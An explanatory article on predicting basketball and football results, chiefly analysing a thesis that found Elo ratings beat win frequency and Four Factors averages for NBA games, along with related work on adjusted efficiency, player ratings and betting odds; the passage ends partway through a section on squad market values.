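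The Four Factors could forecast results better than efficiency does, partly because they show how a team reached its efficiency. Two teams may have allowed the same number of points per 100 possessions, one because it rebounds well and the other because its opponents kept missing three-pointers. The first is more likely to keep it up, but a forecaster couldn't tell the two apart using efficiency alone.

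A team's past averages also depend on the opponents it faced. A team that has shot 56% against the league's worst defenses may be no better than one that has shot 53% against the best. Unlike Elo, a plain average of the Four Factors doesn't correct for opponent strength.

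## Did Elo beat the Four Factors at predicting NBA games?

Elo did better in the main study comparing them. Migliorati tested both on 16 NBA seasons using only pre-game data, and Elo correctly predicted the winner in 67.4% of games, compared with 64.0% for the Four Factors. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But the Four Factors model apparently included no measure of either team's defense, and from 2011–12 onward Elo's lead averaged only about one percentage point.

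He gives the details in his doctoral thesis at the University of Brescia, *Statistical models and algorithms for data mining and machine learning*. In 2022 he and Eugenio Brentari published a short version, *Feature definition for NBA result prediction through Deep Learning*, with the same main results.

### Three ways to describe a matchup

The data cover all 19,138 regular-season games from 2004–05 until 11 March 2020, when the pandemic stopped play. Migliorati left out the playoffs because they follow different rules. He also dropped games for which he couldn't calculate an input, mostly from the first season, which left about 18,000.

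He described each matchup in three ways and built separate models for each:

- Elo: the home team's rating minus the visitors'. Every team starts on 1300, and the scale is 400.
- Win frequency: the share of its past games that the home team has won, minus the same share for the visitors. A home team with 30 wins in 50 games, facing a team with 20 in 50, gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Four Factors: each team's average shooting, turnover, rebounding and free-throw ratios, which makes eight numbers.

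Each description came in two versions. One used all of a team's earlier games and moved the team's figure partway back to the league average before each season. The other averaged only the most recent games, and he chose how many by trial. For Elo, the second version averaged a team's last few ratings.

The models were small neural networks. Each combined its inputs in weighted sums, passed the results through simple functions, and repeated this in one or more layers to estimate the home team's chance of winning. Training adjusted the weights to reduce log loss on past games.

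With Elo as the only input, a network can only learn a curve that turns a rating gap into a win probability. This is close to the two-step method that Szczecinski recommends, so it matters little if Elo's own formula overestimates favorites' chances. As long as the curve rises steadily, the network picks the home team unless the visitors' rating is higher by more than a certain amount. So it's no surprise that networks with many layers did little better than networks with one.

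Migliorati tested the models with four-fold cross-validation. He divided the games at random into four parts, trained the models on three and tested them on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

### The results

The table gives accuracy and AUC for each version. The "split" versions use separate figures for a team's home and away games.

| | All earlier games | Recent games | All earlier games, split | Recent games, split |
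|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 67.2%, 0.712 | 67.4%, 0.712 | 66.5%, 0.700 | 67.1%, 0.710 |
| Win frequency | 66.3%, 0.693 | 66.3%, 0.702 | 65.7%, 0.678 | 65.9%, 0.694 |
| Four Factors | 64.0%, 0.666 | 63.7%, 0.650 | 63.5%, 0.653 | 63.7%, 0.649 |

Every version of Elo was more accurate than every version of win frequency, which in turn was more accurate than every version of the Four Factors. Always picking the home team would have been right 59.3% of the time. The best Elo model beat that baseline by 8.1 percentage points, and the best Four Factors model beat it by 4.7. Over a 1,230-game season, Elo would pick about 41 more winners than the Four Factors and 13 more than win frequency.

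Cross-validation tests every game once, so these figures are based on about 18,000 games. If Elo and the Four Factors picked different winners in a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.3 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between them. Elo's lead over win frequency is only 1.1 points, but chance would not easily produce that either.

A network predicts a home win when its forecast is above a cutoff. Migliorati gives a different cutoff for each model, from 47.9% to 53.4%, instead of using 50% throughout. If he chose the cutoffs using the test games, all of the accuracies are slightly too high. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it ranks the best versions of the three inputs in the same order as accuracy does.

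The study shows that Elo picks winners and ranks games better than these averages do. It reports no Brier scores, log losses or calibration checks, so it doesn't show which model gives more accurate probabilities. The order would probably be the same with networks trained on log loss.

### The best settings

The Elo version that used all earlier games worked best with a K-factor of 30, a home advantage of 40 points and 20% regression to the mean. At K = 30, a rating closes 63% of the gap to a team's true strength in about 23 games, a little over a quarter of a season. With 20% regression, a team that finishes 150 points above average starts the next season 120 above it.

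A home advantage of 40 Elo points looks too small. It gives the home side an expected score of 0.56 against an equal opponent, while a home win rate of 59.3% corresponds to about 65 points. But the network learns how often home teams win, so the 40 points only affect how far the ratings move after each game, and the exact value matters less than it would in ordinary Elo.

The most accurate model averaged each team's last two Elo ratings. Migliorati describes this as considering only the two previous matches, which could mislead because each rating already reflects all the games before it. Averaging raised accuracy only from 67.21% to 67.36%, or about 27 games in 18,000, and left AUC unchanged to four decimal places.

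Regression to the mean made a much bigger difference to win frequency and the Four Factors than to Elo. Without it, win frequency predicted 61.4% of games correctly and the Four Factors about 61%, barely better than always picking the home team, because a running average that starts in 2004 mostly describes players who left long ago. The best results came from moving a team's win frequency 90% of the way back to the league average each season, and its Four Factors 78% of the way, so that teams almost started afresh.

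### Separate home and away figures

One of the study's own ideas was to give each team separate home and away figures. The Detroit Pistons show why this might help. They won five of their first ten games in 2004–05, which looks average, but they won four of five at home and only one of five away.

The idea didn't improve the forecasts. Accuracy fell slightly in five of the six comparisons and was almost unchanged in the sixth. Migliorati and Brentari call the two approaches comparable and say the separate figures are easier to interpret.

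A likely reason is that after splitting the games, each number is based on half as many. Over five games, a team with an even chance in each would have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points in its win percentage, so Detroit's contrast could easily be luck. Part of the contrast is also the usual home advantage, which the network already accounts for. The best amount of regression for Elo also rose from 20% to 60% when he split the games, which fits with noisier ratings.

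### What the Four Factors model didn't know

The eight inputs appear to be each team's own four factors. The thesis defines the ratios from a team's own shots, turnovers, offensive rebounds and free throws, and Migliorati and Brentari count four inputs per team. These inputs are enough to describe a finished game but not to forecast one, because a team's average shooting over its last 42 games doesn't measure how well its opponents shot in those games.

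If two teams have identical offenses, but one allows its opponents an effective field-goal percentage of 52% and the other allows 56%, the difference is worth about seven points a game at 88 shots. The Four Factors network would give both teams the same chance against any opponent. Elo would rate them far apart, because the team with the better defense wins more games. The offensive-rebound share also covers only half of rebounding, since it leaves out how often a team lets its opponents recover their own misses.

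The averages also ignore the strength of opponents. Other researchers had already dealt with both problems. *Predicting college basketball match outcomes using machine learning techniques* (2013), for example, used offensive and defensive versions of the factors and corrected each for the opponent.

A smaller handicap for the Four Factors is that the recent-games version includes games from the previous season without adjusting for the summer's changes. Its best window was 42 games, so before a team's tenth game of the season, 33 of the 42 came from the previous season. Migliorati noticed this problem and built a prototype that added regression to the mean to the recent-games version of win frequency, which improved the results slightly. In the main results, win frequency had the same handicap, with a window of 50 games, and still did better than the Four Factors.

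The study compares Elo, which reflects everything that affects who wins, with eight averages that describe only the two teams' offenses. It shows that Elo predicts games better than those averages, but not that it beats the Four Factors as Oliver meant them.

### Did Elo get more tuning?

The code in the thesis tries 847 combinations of Elo settings, from 11 amounts of regression to the mean, 11 values of home advantage and 7 K-factors. Each version of the Four Factors had only one setting to choose, either the amount of regression or the number of recent games, with roughly a hundred options. For both models, Migliorati kept the settings with the best result and reported that result as the model's performance, without holding back any games for a final check.

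Trying more settings could have inflated Elo's measured accuracy, but probably only slightly. If chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of 847 independent tries would look about 0.6 points too good, and the best of 100 about 0.5. The extra tries would then explain only about 0.1 points of the 3.4-point gap. Neighboring settings also produce similar forecasts, so the number of independent tries is smaller than the number of settings tried.

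The comparison would have been fairer if similar effort had gone into tuning both methods. Elo's three settings control how quickly old games lose influence, how much a home win counts and what happens between seasons, all of which help to describe a basketball team. The Four Factors averages had nothing comparable. They counted every game in a window equally and used the same window for all four factors, although some factors are more consistent than others.

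### Random folds

Because the games were divided at random, a network could train on games from 2018 and then forecast games from 2010. Migliorati says in a footnote that he also trained on the first 14 seasons and tested on the last two. He reports that the predictions were about as good but doesn't give the figures.

The random division probably did little harm, because the inputs for each game still come only from earlier games and the network learns nothing about particular teams. For Elo, the network learns one curve relating the rating gap to the chance of winning, and that relationship is unlikely to change much in 16 years. The Four Factors network has more to learn, including how much each factor is worth, which could change as styles of play change. If so, training on later seasons would help the Four Factors more than Elo, and a strict division by time would widen Elo's lead. The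 settings are a separate matter, because he chose them using the whole period.

### Is it Elo, or just using results?

Win frequency ignores the strength of the opponent and home advantage, yet it came within 1.1 points of Elo's accuracy and was 2.3 points ahead of the Four Factors. By this measure, about two-thirds of Elo's advantage over the Four Factors came from using wins and losses. The rest came from whatever Elo adds, such as its correction for opponents and the greater weight it gives to recent games.

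Other methods that use only results do about as well as Elo. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each team's strength changes over time. Using the first seven of ten NBA seasons as a base, the model predicted the winners in the last three. Its accuracy was similar to Elo's, and slightly higher on average with one choice of how much past data to use. Elo's accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular form of its update.

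The experiment can't show whether Elo did better because match results are better than box scores for forecasting or because the eight box-score averages left out defense, which results reflect. A model with points scored and allowed per 100 possessions, or with all sixteen offensive and defensive averages, would show how much of the gap comes from each. Migliorati also compared Elo and the Four Factors only as alternatives. If a network given both were more accurate than one given Elo alone, the factors would contain something that Elo misses, even if they are worse by themselves.

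### Season by season

Migliorati also lists the accuracy of the best model of each type in each season from 2005–06 to 2019–20. Elo was more accurate than the Four Factors in 13 of the 15 seasons, but its lead varied widely. These are the averages of the season figures.

| | 2005–06 to 2010–11 | 2011–12 to 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | about 68% | about 67% |
| Win frequency | 68.1% | 65.3% |
| Four Factors | 63.0% | 65.8% |

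Elo led the Four Factors by about five points in the first six seasons and by about one point afterwards. Most of the change came from the Four Factors, which improved by almost three points. Win frequency got worse by about the same amount, and the Four Factors, though an incomplete box-score model, beat it in six of the last nine seasons.

The single-season figures are noisy because, according to the thesis, they come from one run with one test set. They match whole numbers of correct picks out of roughly 300 games a season, or about 4,475 games in total, a quarter of the 18,000.

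| Season | Test games | Elo correct | Win frequency correct | Four Factors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 324 | 208 | 215 | 202 |
| 2014–15 | 302 | 213 | 200 | 205 |
| 2019–20 | 270 | 171 | 168 | 172 |

The Four Factors beat Elo in two seasons, one of which was 2019–20, when they led by a single game. Elo did best in 2014–15, when it predicted 70.5% of games correctly and led by eight games. With 300 games, the standard error of one model's accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points. If two models disagree on a fifth of the games, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.6 percentage points. A lead in any one season is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and the 70.5% doesn't show that Elo can reach 70% in general.

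The estimates for the two longer periods are more reliable. With the same assumption about disagreements, the standard error of Elo's lead is about 1.0 point for the early seasons and 0.9 for the later ones. The early five-point lead is clearly real, but the later lead was only one point, and its true value could be zero or nearer three. The four-point drop between the periods is about three standard errors, which would be strong evidence if somebody had chosen the dividing line in advance. Choosing it after seeing the figures makes the drop look more significant than it is.

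Migliorati doesn't discuss the change, and his data don't show what caused it. The overall gap of 3.4 points is an average of a large early lead and a small later one, and the later one is probably the better guide to recent basketball.

### Are box scores near their limit?

The low accuracy of the Four Factors surprised Migliorati, who suggested that maybe methods based on box-score statistics are close to their limit. In the short version, Migliorati and Brentari make the same suggestion without the "maybe". Migliorati thinks forecasters would gain more from other kinds of information, such as injuries, travel, referees, news, betting markets and the abilities of individual players.

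The experiment doesn't support a claim about box scores in general. All four versions of the Four Factors model scored between 63.5% and 64.0%, but they all left out defense, ignored opponents and weighted every game equally in the average. Their similar scores therefore don't show how well a model with better inputs would do.

Other pre-game models that use box-score statistics have been more accurate, but none of them tests the box score alone. In his master's thesis, *Basketball Analytics*, Ferrario (2021) combined team averages with the league standings over six NBA seasons and picked 757 of 1,091 test games correctly (69.4%). The standard error is 1.4 points, so this result is only loosely comparable with Migliorati's 67.4%. He also found Elo ratings to be one of the most powerful tools for describing and predicting a team's performance.

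In *Predicting Season Outcomes for the NBA*, González Dos Santos, Wang and colleagues reached 69.9% accuracy for the 2008–09 to 2017–18 seasons, training only on seasons before the one being predicted. Their model used the previous season's offensive and defensive Four Factors, along with current records, recent results, salaries, draft picks and a measure of each player's contribution. The most useful input was how well a team's returning players had performed the year before. Like Migliorati, they chose the model's settings using the same accuracies they report.

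They also compared the model with Elo on playoff results rather than single games. They simulated each season 10,000 times and ranked the teams by how often each team reached each round of the playoffs. Their model's favorite won the championship in five of the ten seasons, and the team with the highest Elo rating at the start of the season won in two. The Elo ratings didn't change during the season or account for summer signings, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of player information than of how well Elo forecasts games.

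*Long-Sequence LSTM Modeling for NBA Game Outcome Prediction* (Rios, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher accuracy, 72.4%, and an AUC of 0.761. It used a type of neural network that processes games in order, and based each forecast on the previous 9,840 games, equivalent to eight seasons. The inputs were more than 30 statistics from each team's most recent game, along with the team's wins and losses.

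This is weak evidence that box scores can beat Elo. The model's AUC of 0.761 is higher than the 0.753 for Polymarket's prices an hour before tip-off in the 2026 season, even though those prices reflect injuries and line-ups, which the model doesn't use. The comparison is rough because the seasons differ, but a model that seems to beat the market using past box scores needs a careful check. Rios and colleagues don't say which games they held back for testing. Even a plain logistic regression on the same inputs got 70.1%. When they ranked the inputs with another algorithm, losses ranked first and wins second, ahead of every shooting and rebounding figure.

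The most useful independent test, *Predictions of european basketball match results with machine learning algorithms*, used 5,214 games from the Euroleague, the Eurocup, and the Greek and Spanish leagues between 2013 and 2018. It avoids two of the problems in Migliorati's study by tuning Elo on the earlier seasons and testing on the last one, and by giving its models the statistics teams allowed as well as those they achieved. The models also had two other rating systems and each team's form over its last ten games to draw on.

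The researchers then counted how often their algorithms used each input. Elo and the other rating systems were among the best predictors, which agrees with Migliorati. But so were the measures of current form, and the two that appeared most often, John Hollinger's game score and the floor impact counter, are both calculated from box-score counts. The algorithms would probably have used them less if box scores added nothing to ratings. This is evidence that box scores help, but it doesn't show how much, because an input can be used often without adding much accuracy.

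## Do better-built box-score measures catch up with Elo?

Better-built box-score measures probably catch up with Elo, although few studies have tested this directly. The Four Factors averages that did worse than Elo in Migliorati's study left out defense and ignored the strength of opponents. Ken Pomeroy's college ratings use both offensive and defensive efficiency and correct each for the opponents a team has played.

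Most research on this correction uses college games, because college schedules differ far more than NBA schedules. More than 300 teams play about 30 games each and choose many of their own opponents, so a good record may only reflect an easy schedule. Teams also play at very different speeds. In 2013–14, Northwestern State had 79.3 possessions a game and Miami had 60.6, so a 10-point win for Miami was about the same margin per possession as a 13-point win for Northwestern State.

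### Correcting efficiency for opponents

Shi, Moorthy and Zimmermann (2013), in *Predicting NCAAB match outcomes using ML techniques*, set out Pomeroy's correction as two formulas:

adjusted offense = points scored per 100 possessions × league average / opponent's adjusted defense

adjusted defense = points allowed per 100 possessions × league average / opponent's adjusted offense

Pomeroy applies the formulas to each game and then averages the results, giving recent games more weight. For defense, a lower number is better. The table applies the formulas to the season averages of two invented teams, in a league where the average is 100.

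| | Northern | Southern |
|---|---|---|
| Points scored | 110 | 105 |
| Points allowed | 95 | 100 |
| Opponents' adjusted defense | 106 | 95 |
| Opponents' adjusted offense | 94 | 106 |
| Adjusted offense | 110 × 100/106 = 103.8 | 105 × 100/95 = 110.5 |
| Adjusted defense | 95 × 100/94 = 101.1 | 100 × 100/106 = 94.3 |
| Adjusted margin | +2.7 | +16.2 |

Northern outscored its opponents by 15 points per 100 possessions and Southern by 5. But Northern played weak teams and Southern played strong ones, and after the correction for opponent strength, Southern is 13.5 points better.

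The calculation is circular, because the opponents' adjusted figures depend on those of their own opponents. The usual solution is to start with everyone's raw figures, adjust them all, and repeat with the adjusted figures until they stop changing.

To turn the figures into a forecast, Pomeroy uses the Pythagorean expectation, which the baseball analyst Bill James invented:

chance of beating an average team = offense^y / (offense^y + defense^y)

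According to Ferrario, estimates of the exponent y in basketball range from 13 to 17. With 13.91, the value in Daryl Morey's original basketball version, Southern would beat an average team 90% of the time and Northern 59%. Another James formula, log5, gives the forecast for a game between them. Southern's odds against an average team are 9.05 to 1 and Northern's are 1.44 to 1, so Southern's odds against Northern are 9.05/1.44 = 6.3 to 1, an 86% chance of winning. With the uncorrected figures, Northern would have been an 80% favorite.

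Dividing one team's odds of beating an average opponent by the other team's gives the odds that the first team beats the second. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Elo also uses, with those odds as the teams' strengths. An 86% chance of winning corresponds to an Elo gap of about 320 points. Elo and adjusted efficiency can therefore use the same forecasting formula, and they differ mainly in how they estimate strength.

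Elo corrects for opponents automatically, because a win over a weak team earns few points. But it uses the opponent's rating on the day of the game and doesn't revise the correction later. Adjusted efficiency, by contrast, can be recalculated in March, so if a team that looked weak in November turns out to be excellent, its early opponents get credit for having played a strong team.

### What the correction is worth

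Kaggle, a website that runs forecasting contests, held its first contest for the men's NCAA tournament in 2014. Entrants gave a win probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams, and the entry with the lowest log loss over 63 games won. The winning entry, out of 433, blended a model based on Pomeroy's efficiencies with one based on point spreads.

The winners built the efficiency model by logistic regression, which uses a logistic curve to turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They trained it on regular-season games played before 1 March in the 11 seasons from 2002–03 to 2012–13, and tested it on the games after that date. Each version in the table also included whether the game was on a neutral court.

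| Inputs for both teams | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted offense and defense | 0.538 |
| Pomeroy's overall rating | 0.496 |
| Adjusted offense and defense | 0.487 |
| Adjusted offense and defense, plus overall rating | 0.487 |
| Adjusted offense and defense, with all two-way combinations | 0.488 |

Correcting for opponents lowered log loss by 0.051, a very large improvement for sports forecasting. More complicated models did not improve the forecasts further. The correction would help less in the NBA, where every team plays all the others and schedules are nearly equal by the end of the season.

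The test used efficiencies from the end of each season, after the tournament, so they already reflected the results of the games being forecast. The winners expected this to matter little, since most of a team's games come before March. The adjusted and unadjusted figures both had this problem, so the gap between them is probably mostly real, but 0.487 is somewhat better than a forecast using only pre-tournament data would have achieved.

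### Point spreads

The winners' other model used the point spread, a bookmaker's prediction of the margin. If the spread on the home team is −5.5, a bet on that team pays only if it wins by six or more. Like betting odds, spreads are a hard benchmark for a rating to beat. The winners fitted a logistic regression to 65,043 games from 12 seasons to estimate how often a favorite with a given spread wins.

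Bookmakers publish a spread only when they know who is playing, so real spreads existed for just the first 32 tournament games. The winners had to estimate the others from that season's results, which made their spread model partly a rating system too.

On the tournaments from 2008 to 2013, the best blend gave 69% of the weight to efficiency and 31% to the spread. The winners suspected that the end-of-season figures had made the efficiency model look more accurate than it was, so they submitted one entry that gave it 75% of the weight and another that gave it 25%. The first won with a log loss of 0.530, and the second would have finished fourth with 0.541.

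The winners' result is evidence that adjusted efficiency and spreads are both good forecasts, but it doesn't show that efficiency is better. The two entries had a correlation of 0.94, and 63 games are too few to separate forecasts that similar. The winners also simulated the contest and found that an entry with the exact win probabilities would have had at best about an even chance of finishing in the top 10.

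### Adjusted efficiency and the Four Factors

Shi and colleagues compared adjusted efficiency with the Four Factors on college games from the 2009 to 2013 seasons. For each season, they trained several standard algorithms on the earlier seasons back to 2008 and tested them on about 5,400 games. The Four Factors covered both offense and defense, and they corrected each factor for opponents in the same way as efficiency. These are the accuracies of their two best algorithms in two of the seasons:

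| | Adjusted efficiency | Adjusted Four Factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, naive Bayes | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| 2011, neural network | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| 2013, naive Bayes | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| 2013, neural network | 72.2% | 70.9% |

The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues concluded that the Four Factors were similar but slightly worse. Information about how a team scored its points seems to add little to a forecast that already uses how many it scored.

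Shi and colleagues also found that the Four Factors, without a correction for opponents, predicted winners about as well as adjusted efficiency, which includes one. This seems to conflict with the large gain in the Kaggle winners' test. One possible reason is that they measured accuracy, which is less sensitive than the log loss used in the Kaggle contest. Another is that teams in the same conference face similar schedules, so the correction largely cancels out when they play each other. Shi and colleagues' adjusted figures were also more extreme than Pomeroy's, which suggests that their version of the correction added some noise.

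The way they averaged games also mattered. One method always gave the latest game 20% of the weight, much as Elo uses a constant K-factor. The other gave last season's figure a weight of 1, the first game 2, the second game 3 and so on. This second method, which gives the latest game only 6% of the weight after 30 games, consistently did better. Dropping last season's figure made accuracy slightly worse.

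Shi and colleagues thought the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They noticed that the best public college rankings were also no more than about 74% to 75% accurate, and suggested that either everyone was using the same kind of inputs or the remaining games were unpredictable.

### How much the score adds to the result

If efficiency does as well as the Four Factors, the final score may be the most useful part of the box score. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) cites a 2013 comparison by Barrow and colleagues that also suggests this. They tested how well various ranking methods predict results from win–loss records and from score differences. Least-squares and random-walker methods were among the most predictive, especially when they used score differences.

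A least-squares rating gives each team a number so that the differences between teams match the margins of victory as closely as possible. Suppose A beat B by 10, B beat C by 4, and A beat C by 8. No set of ratings fits all three results, but the closest is +6 for A, −2 for B and −4 for C, which misses each margin by two points. A random-walker rating is based on an imaginary fan who keeps switching between teams that have played each other, usually to the winner. Each team's rating is the share of time the fan spends supporting it. Both methods adjust for the strength of opponents, because beating a highly rated team counts for more.

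Margins help because they carry more information per game than wins and losses. Suppose a team is three points better than its opponents on average, and its margins have a standard deviation of 12 points. It will win about 60% of its games. After n games, its average margin will be about 0.25√n standard errors above zero, while its win percentage will be about 0.20√n standard errors above 50%. The average margin over 50 games is therefore about as informative as a win–loss record over 77 games.

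Some forms of Elo also have that advantage. FiveThirtyEight's NBA ratings and COOPER use the margin of victory, so they have most of the same information as adjusted efficiency. Efficiency also divides by possessions, which matters more in college basketball than in the NBA, where teams play at more similar speeds. Real margins are less informative than in this calculation because teams that are far ahead rest their best players.

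### Direct tests against Elo

*Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability* (Maddox, Sides and Harvill, 2022) presents a model that starts from a pre-game probability and updates an NBA team's chance of winning during the game. To choose that starting probability, the paper compared FiveThirtyEight's Elo ratings with the power ratings of TeamRankings, a sports-statistics website, on the regular seasons of 2018–19 and 2019–20, up to the Covid shutdown.

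| Source of the probability | Brier score before the game | Average Brier score during the game |
|---|---|---|
| TeamRankings | 0.2167 | 0.1598 |
| FiveThirtyEight's Elo | 0.2179 | 0.1605 |

TeamRankings' pregame Brier score was better by 0.0012. Both forecasts were about 0.025 better than giving every home team the same chance. The seasons contained about 2,200 games, and if the two forecasts typically differed by five percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.001, so the lead could easily be luck. The test also doesn't separate the inputs to TeamRankings' ratings, so it can't show whether box-score statistics produced the lead.

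Ferrario's thesis gives more detail about the inputs. He used 7,276 NBA games from 2012–13 to 2017–18 and gave his models 87 inputs, including Elo ratings, standings and averages of box-score statistics. The averages covered either the last seven games or all earlier ones, with recent games counting more. He trained 51 models on a random 85% of the games and tested them on the rest.

Before building the models, he checked how often simple rules picked the winner. The team with the higher Elo rating won 64.9% of games, the team with the better record won 64.1%, and the home team won about 58.5%. His Elo rule was weaker than it could have been because it ignored home advantage when picking winners, although his rating updates included a 69-point home advantage. Every team also started at 1500 in 2012, so the ratings took much of the first season to settle.

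He then listed the five inputs that each model relied on most. In 38 of the 51 models, the top input was a log5 forecast based on home advantage and the total points each team had scored and allowed. The home team's Elo rating came first in 12 others and second in 37. In 28 models, the top five inputs were, in order, the log5 forecast, the home team's Elo rating and win percentage, and the visitors' Elo rating and win percentage, none of which is a shooting, rebounding or turnover figure.

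Ferrario's log5 forecast doesn't correct for opponents, because he had dropped his measures of schedule strength. Elo was the main source of that correction, which may be why the models used both Elo and log5. But he also removed inputs that were highly correlated with others, so some box-score figures may have been missing only because they duplicated other inputs. One of the better models relied mainly on the log5 forecast and some unusual statistics, such as the share of the visitors' baskets that came from a pass. This suggests that an input can rank highly without being necessary for good forecasts.

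His final model, which combined three of the 51, had an accuracy of 69.4%. That figure is probably slightly too high because he compared the models on the same 1,091 games. Ordinary logistic regression got 66.7% on those games, or 29 fewer correct predictions.

Hemenway's *Predicting NBA Game Results with Machine Learning* found a similar pattern in 11,191 games from 2010–11 to 2023–24. Its inputs were box-score averages over each team's last five games and a comparison of the teams' wins. The comparison of wins and its combination with home advantage had the largest effect on the forecasts, followed by the recent margin of victory. Shooting, steals, offensive rebounding and the ratio of assists to turnovers had only marginal effects. Shooting over five games depends heavily on luck, so this result probably understates what a longer shooting average would contribute.

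### Removing one group of inputs at a time

A researcher can test whether box scores add anything to Elo by training a model on both, removing one, and measuring how much worse the forecasts get. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* reports such a test for men's and women's college tournament games. Its models used four groups of inputs: Elo ratings, least-squares ratings fitted to each season's margins, season averages of box-score statistics, and seeds, which are the ranks from 1 to 16 that a committee gives teams in each part of the bracket. The Elo ratings used a K-factor of 100, which closes 63% of the gap between a team's rating and its true strength in about seven games.

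| Inputs removed | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares ratings | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| Elo ratings | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Box-score averages | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Seeds | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Removing either Elo or the box scores made the forecasts worse, but removing Elo hurt them more. Taken at face value, this means box scores contain information that neither Elo nor the margins capture.

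The exact figures may not be reliable. The validation games came from the 2024 tournaments, which had only about 130 games in total, so the order of the top two could easily be luck. The large losses from removing either the least-squares or the Elo ratings are also surprising, because the two measure much the same thing and each should be able to fill in for the other. Another table in the paper marks average points per game as not included, so it is unclear what the box-score group contained.

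Two other recent college models use efficiency statistics without Elo. *March Madness Tournament Predictions Model* (McIver, Avalos and Nayak, 2025) fits a logistic regression to NCAA tournaments from 2013 to 2023. It starts with 16 statistics and keeps four: adjusted offense, adjusted defense, an overall power rating and the two-point shooting percentage a team allowed. Accuracy on the test games was 75.4% with all 16 and 74.6% with four. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 126 games. If that is the size, the difference is one game, and each figure has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

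It makes sense that the selection kept two-point rather than three-point defense, because opponents' three-point shooting depends heavily on luck. But the model uses one set of statistics per team for the whole year. If the dataset's figures date from after the tournament, they include its results, as did the Pomeroy figures that the Kaggle winners used.

In *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis*, Wu, Smith and colleagues (2026) used 26 of Pomeroy's statistics, covering efficiency, schedule strength and luck. They trained five algorithms on tournaments from 2001 to 2022, combined the algorithms' rankings of the teams, and forecast the 2024 tournament. The combination picked 47 of 63 winners (74.6%), and the best of ten public ranking systems picked 46 (73.0%). Testing on a later tournament is better than testing on a random split, but one tournament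 is too small a sample to show which of two methods this close is more accurate.

In the NBA, the main recent model that doesn't use Elo is a neural network by Rios and colleagues. They were surprised that three-point shooting ranked near the bottom of their inputs, given how much the NBA now depends on it. Their inputs also included both teams' records, which already contain much of what Elo would add, so it isn't a test of box scores alone.

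### Forecasts built from players

Elo and team averages both describe the team that played the earlier games, so neither reflects a star's injury until the team has played without that player. Player-based forecasts instead rate each player and add up the ratings of those expected to play, weighted by their minutes.

Suppose a star makes his team six points better per 100 possessions than his substitute does, and plays 36 of a game's 48 minutes. Without him, the team is 4.5 points worse per 100 possessions. At COOPER's rate of 28.5 rating points per point of margin, that is a drop of about 128 rating points, which would reduce his team's chance of winning an even game to 32%. A player-based forecast accounts for his absence before the next game. An Elo rating with K = 20 would take about 35 games to fall by 63% of that amount, and would be too low when he returned.

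Rating players is harder than rating teams because ten players are on the court at once. Adjusted plus-minus uses a regression to estimate how each player changes the score, allowing for teammates and opponents. The effects of two teammates who nearly always play together are hard to separate, so the regularized version pulls every estimate toward a prior guess, most strongly for players with little playing time.

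*Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (2026) applies the same idea to five-player lineups, using the individual players' ratings as the prior guess. As with teams, raw efficiency doesn't account for the opposition, so two lineups can have the same figure even if one faced the best opposing players and the other played mostly at the end of games that were already decided. For lineups with several hundred possessions, raw efficiency predicted scoring almost as well as the adjusted rating did, so the adjustment helps most when there is little data.

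FiveThirtyEight used to combine Elo with its RAPTOR player ratings in its NBA forecasts. Rios and colleagues mention that system as a model for their own, which they expect would improve if they added line-ups, trades and signings. The season forecasts of González Dos Santos and colleagues, which relied heavily on returning players, also suggest that player information is useful.

A player-based forecast also has to predict who will play and for how long. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, a 2026 review, rates the evidence on predicting injuries and absences as only "emerging". Models exist, but few researchers have tested them on later seasons or checked their calibration. The review also found little testing of how accurate players' ratings remain after the players change teams or roles, which is when a player-based forecast should have its biggest advantage over Elo.

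Polymarket prices give a rough idea of how much late news improves forecasts. Their AUC rose by only 0.012 between a day and an hour before tip-off, the period when teams confirm who is playing. That gain is an average over all games, including the many in which no important player was in doubt, and it excludes the effect of injuries that traders already knew about the day before.

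## How does Elo compare with richer data and betting odds in football and tennis?

In football, Elo forecasts matches about as well as squad market values or ratings of individual players do, and adding either to Elo helps a little. Betting odds have done better than Elo in both football and tennis, partly because they reflect news about the next match and partly because they measure a team's strength with less noise than results do.

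Richer data should help more in football than in basketball, because football teams score so few goals that the side that plays better often fails to win.

### Elo against regression models and bookmakers

Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), in *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, calculated two sets of Elo ratings for football teams, one from results alone and one that also used the margin of victory, so that a 3–0 win moved the ratings more than a 2–1 win. They turned each rating gap into probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win with an ordered logit model, which puts two thresholds on a logistic curve, much as Milvang did for draws in chess.

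They then compared both versions with six other forecasts over eight seasons, from 2000–01 to 2007–08. Kendall (2012), an academic who summarized the paper on his blog, lists the six. Two were naive: a random guess, and the past frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins. Two were regression models that John Goddard had developed for forecasting goals and results. The last two used bookmakers' odds, one the average and the other the highest on offer.

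Both Elo versions, which use one number per team, did better than the naive forecasts and Goddard's football regression models, but significantly worse than the bookmakers' odds.

### What a squad is worth

A club's Elo rating in August still reflects last season's team, whereas squad values from the website Transfermarkt can change as soon as the players do. Visitors to the site estimate what each player would cost to buy, and the site averages their estimates, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *England favoured by football fans to win the European Championship*. A squad's value is the sum of its players' values.

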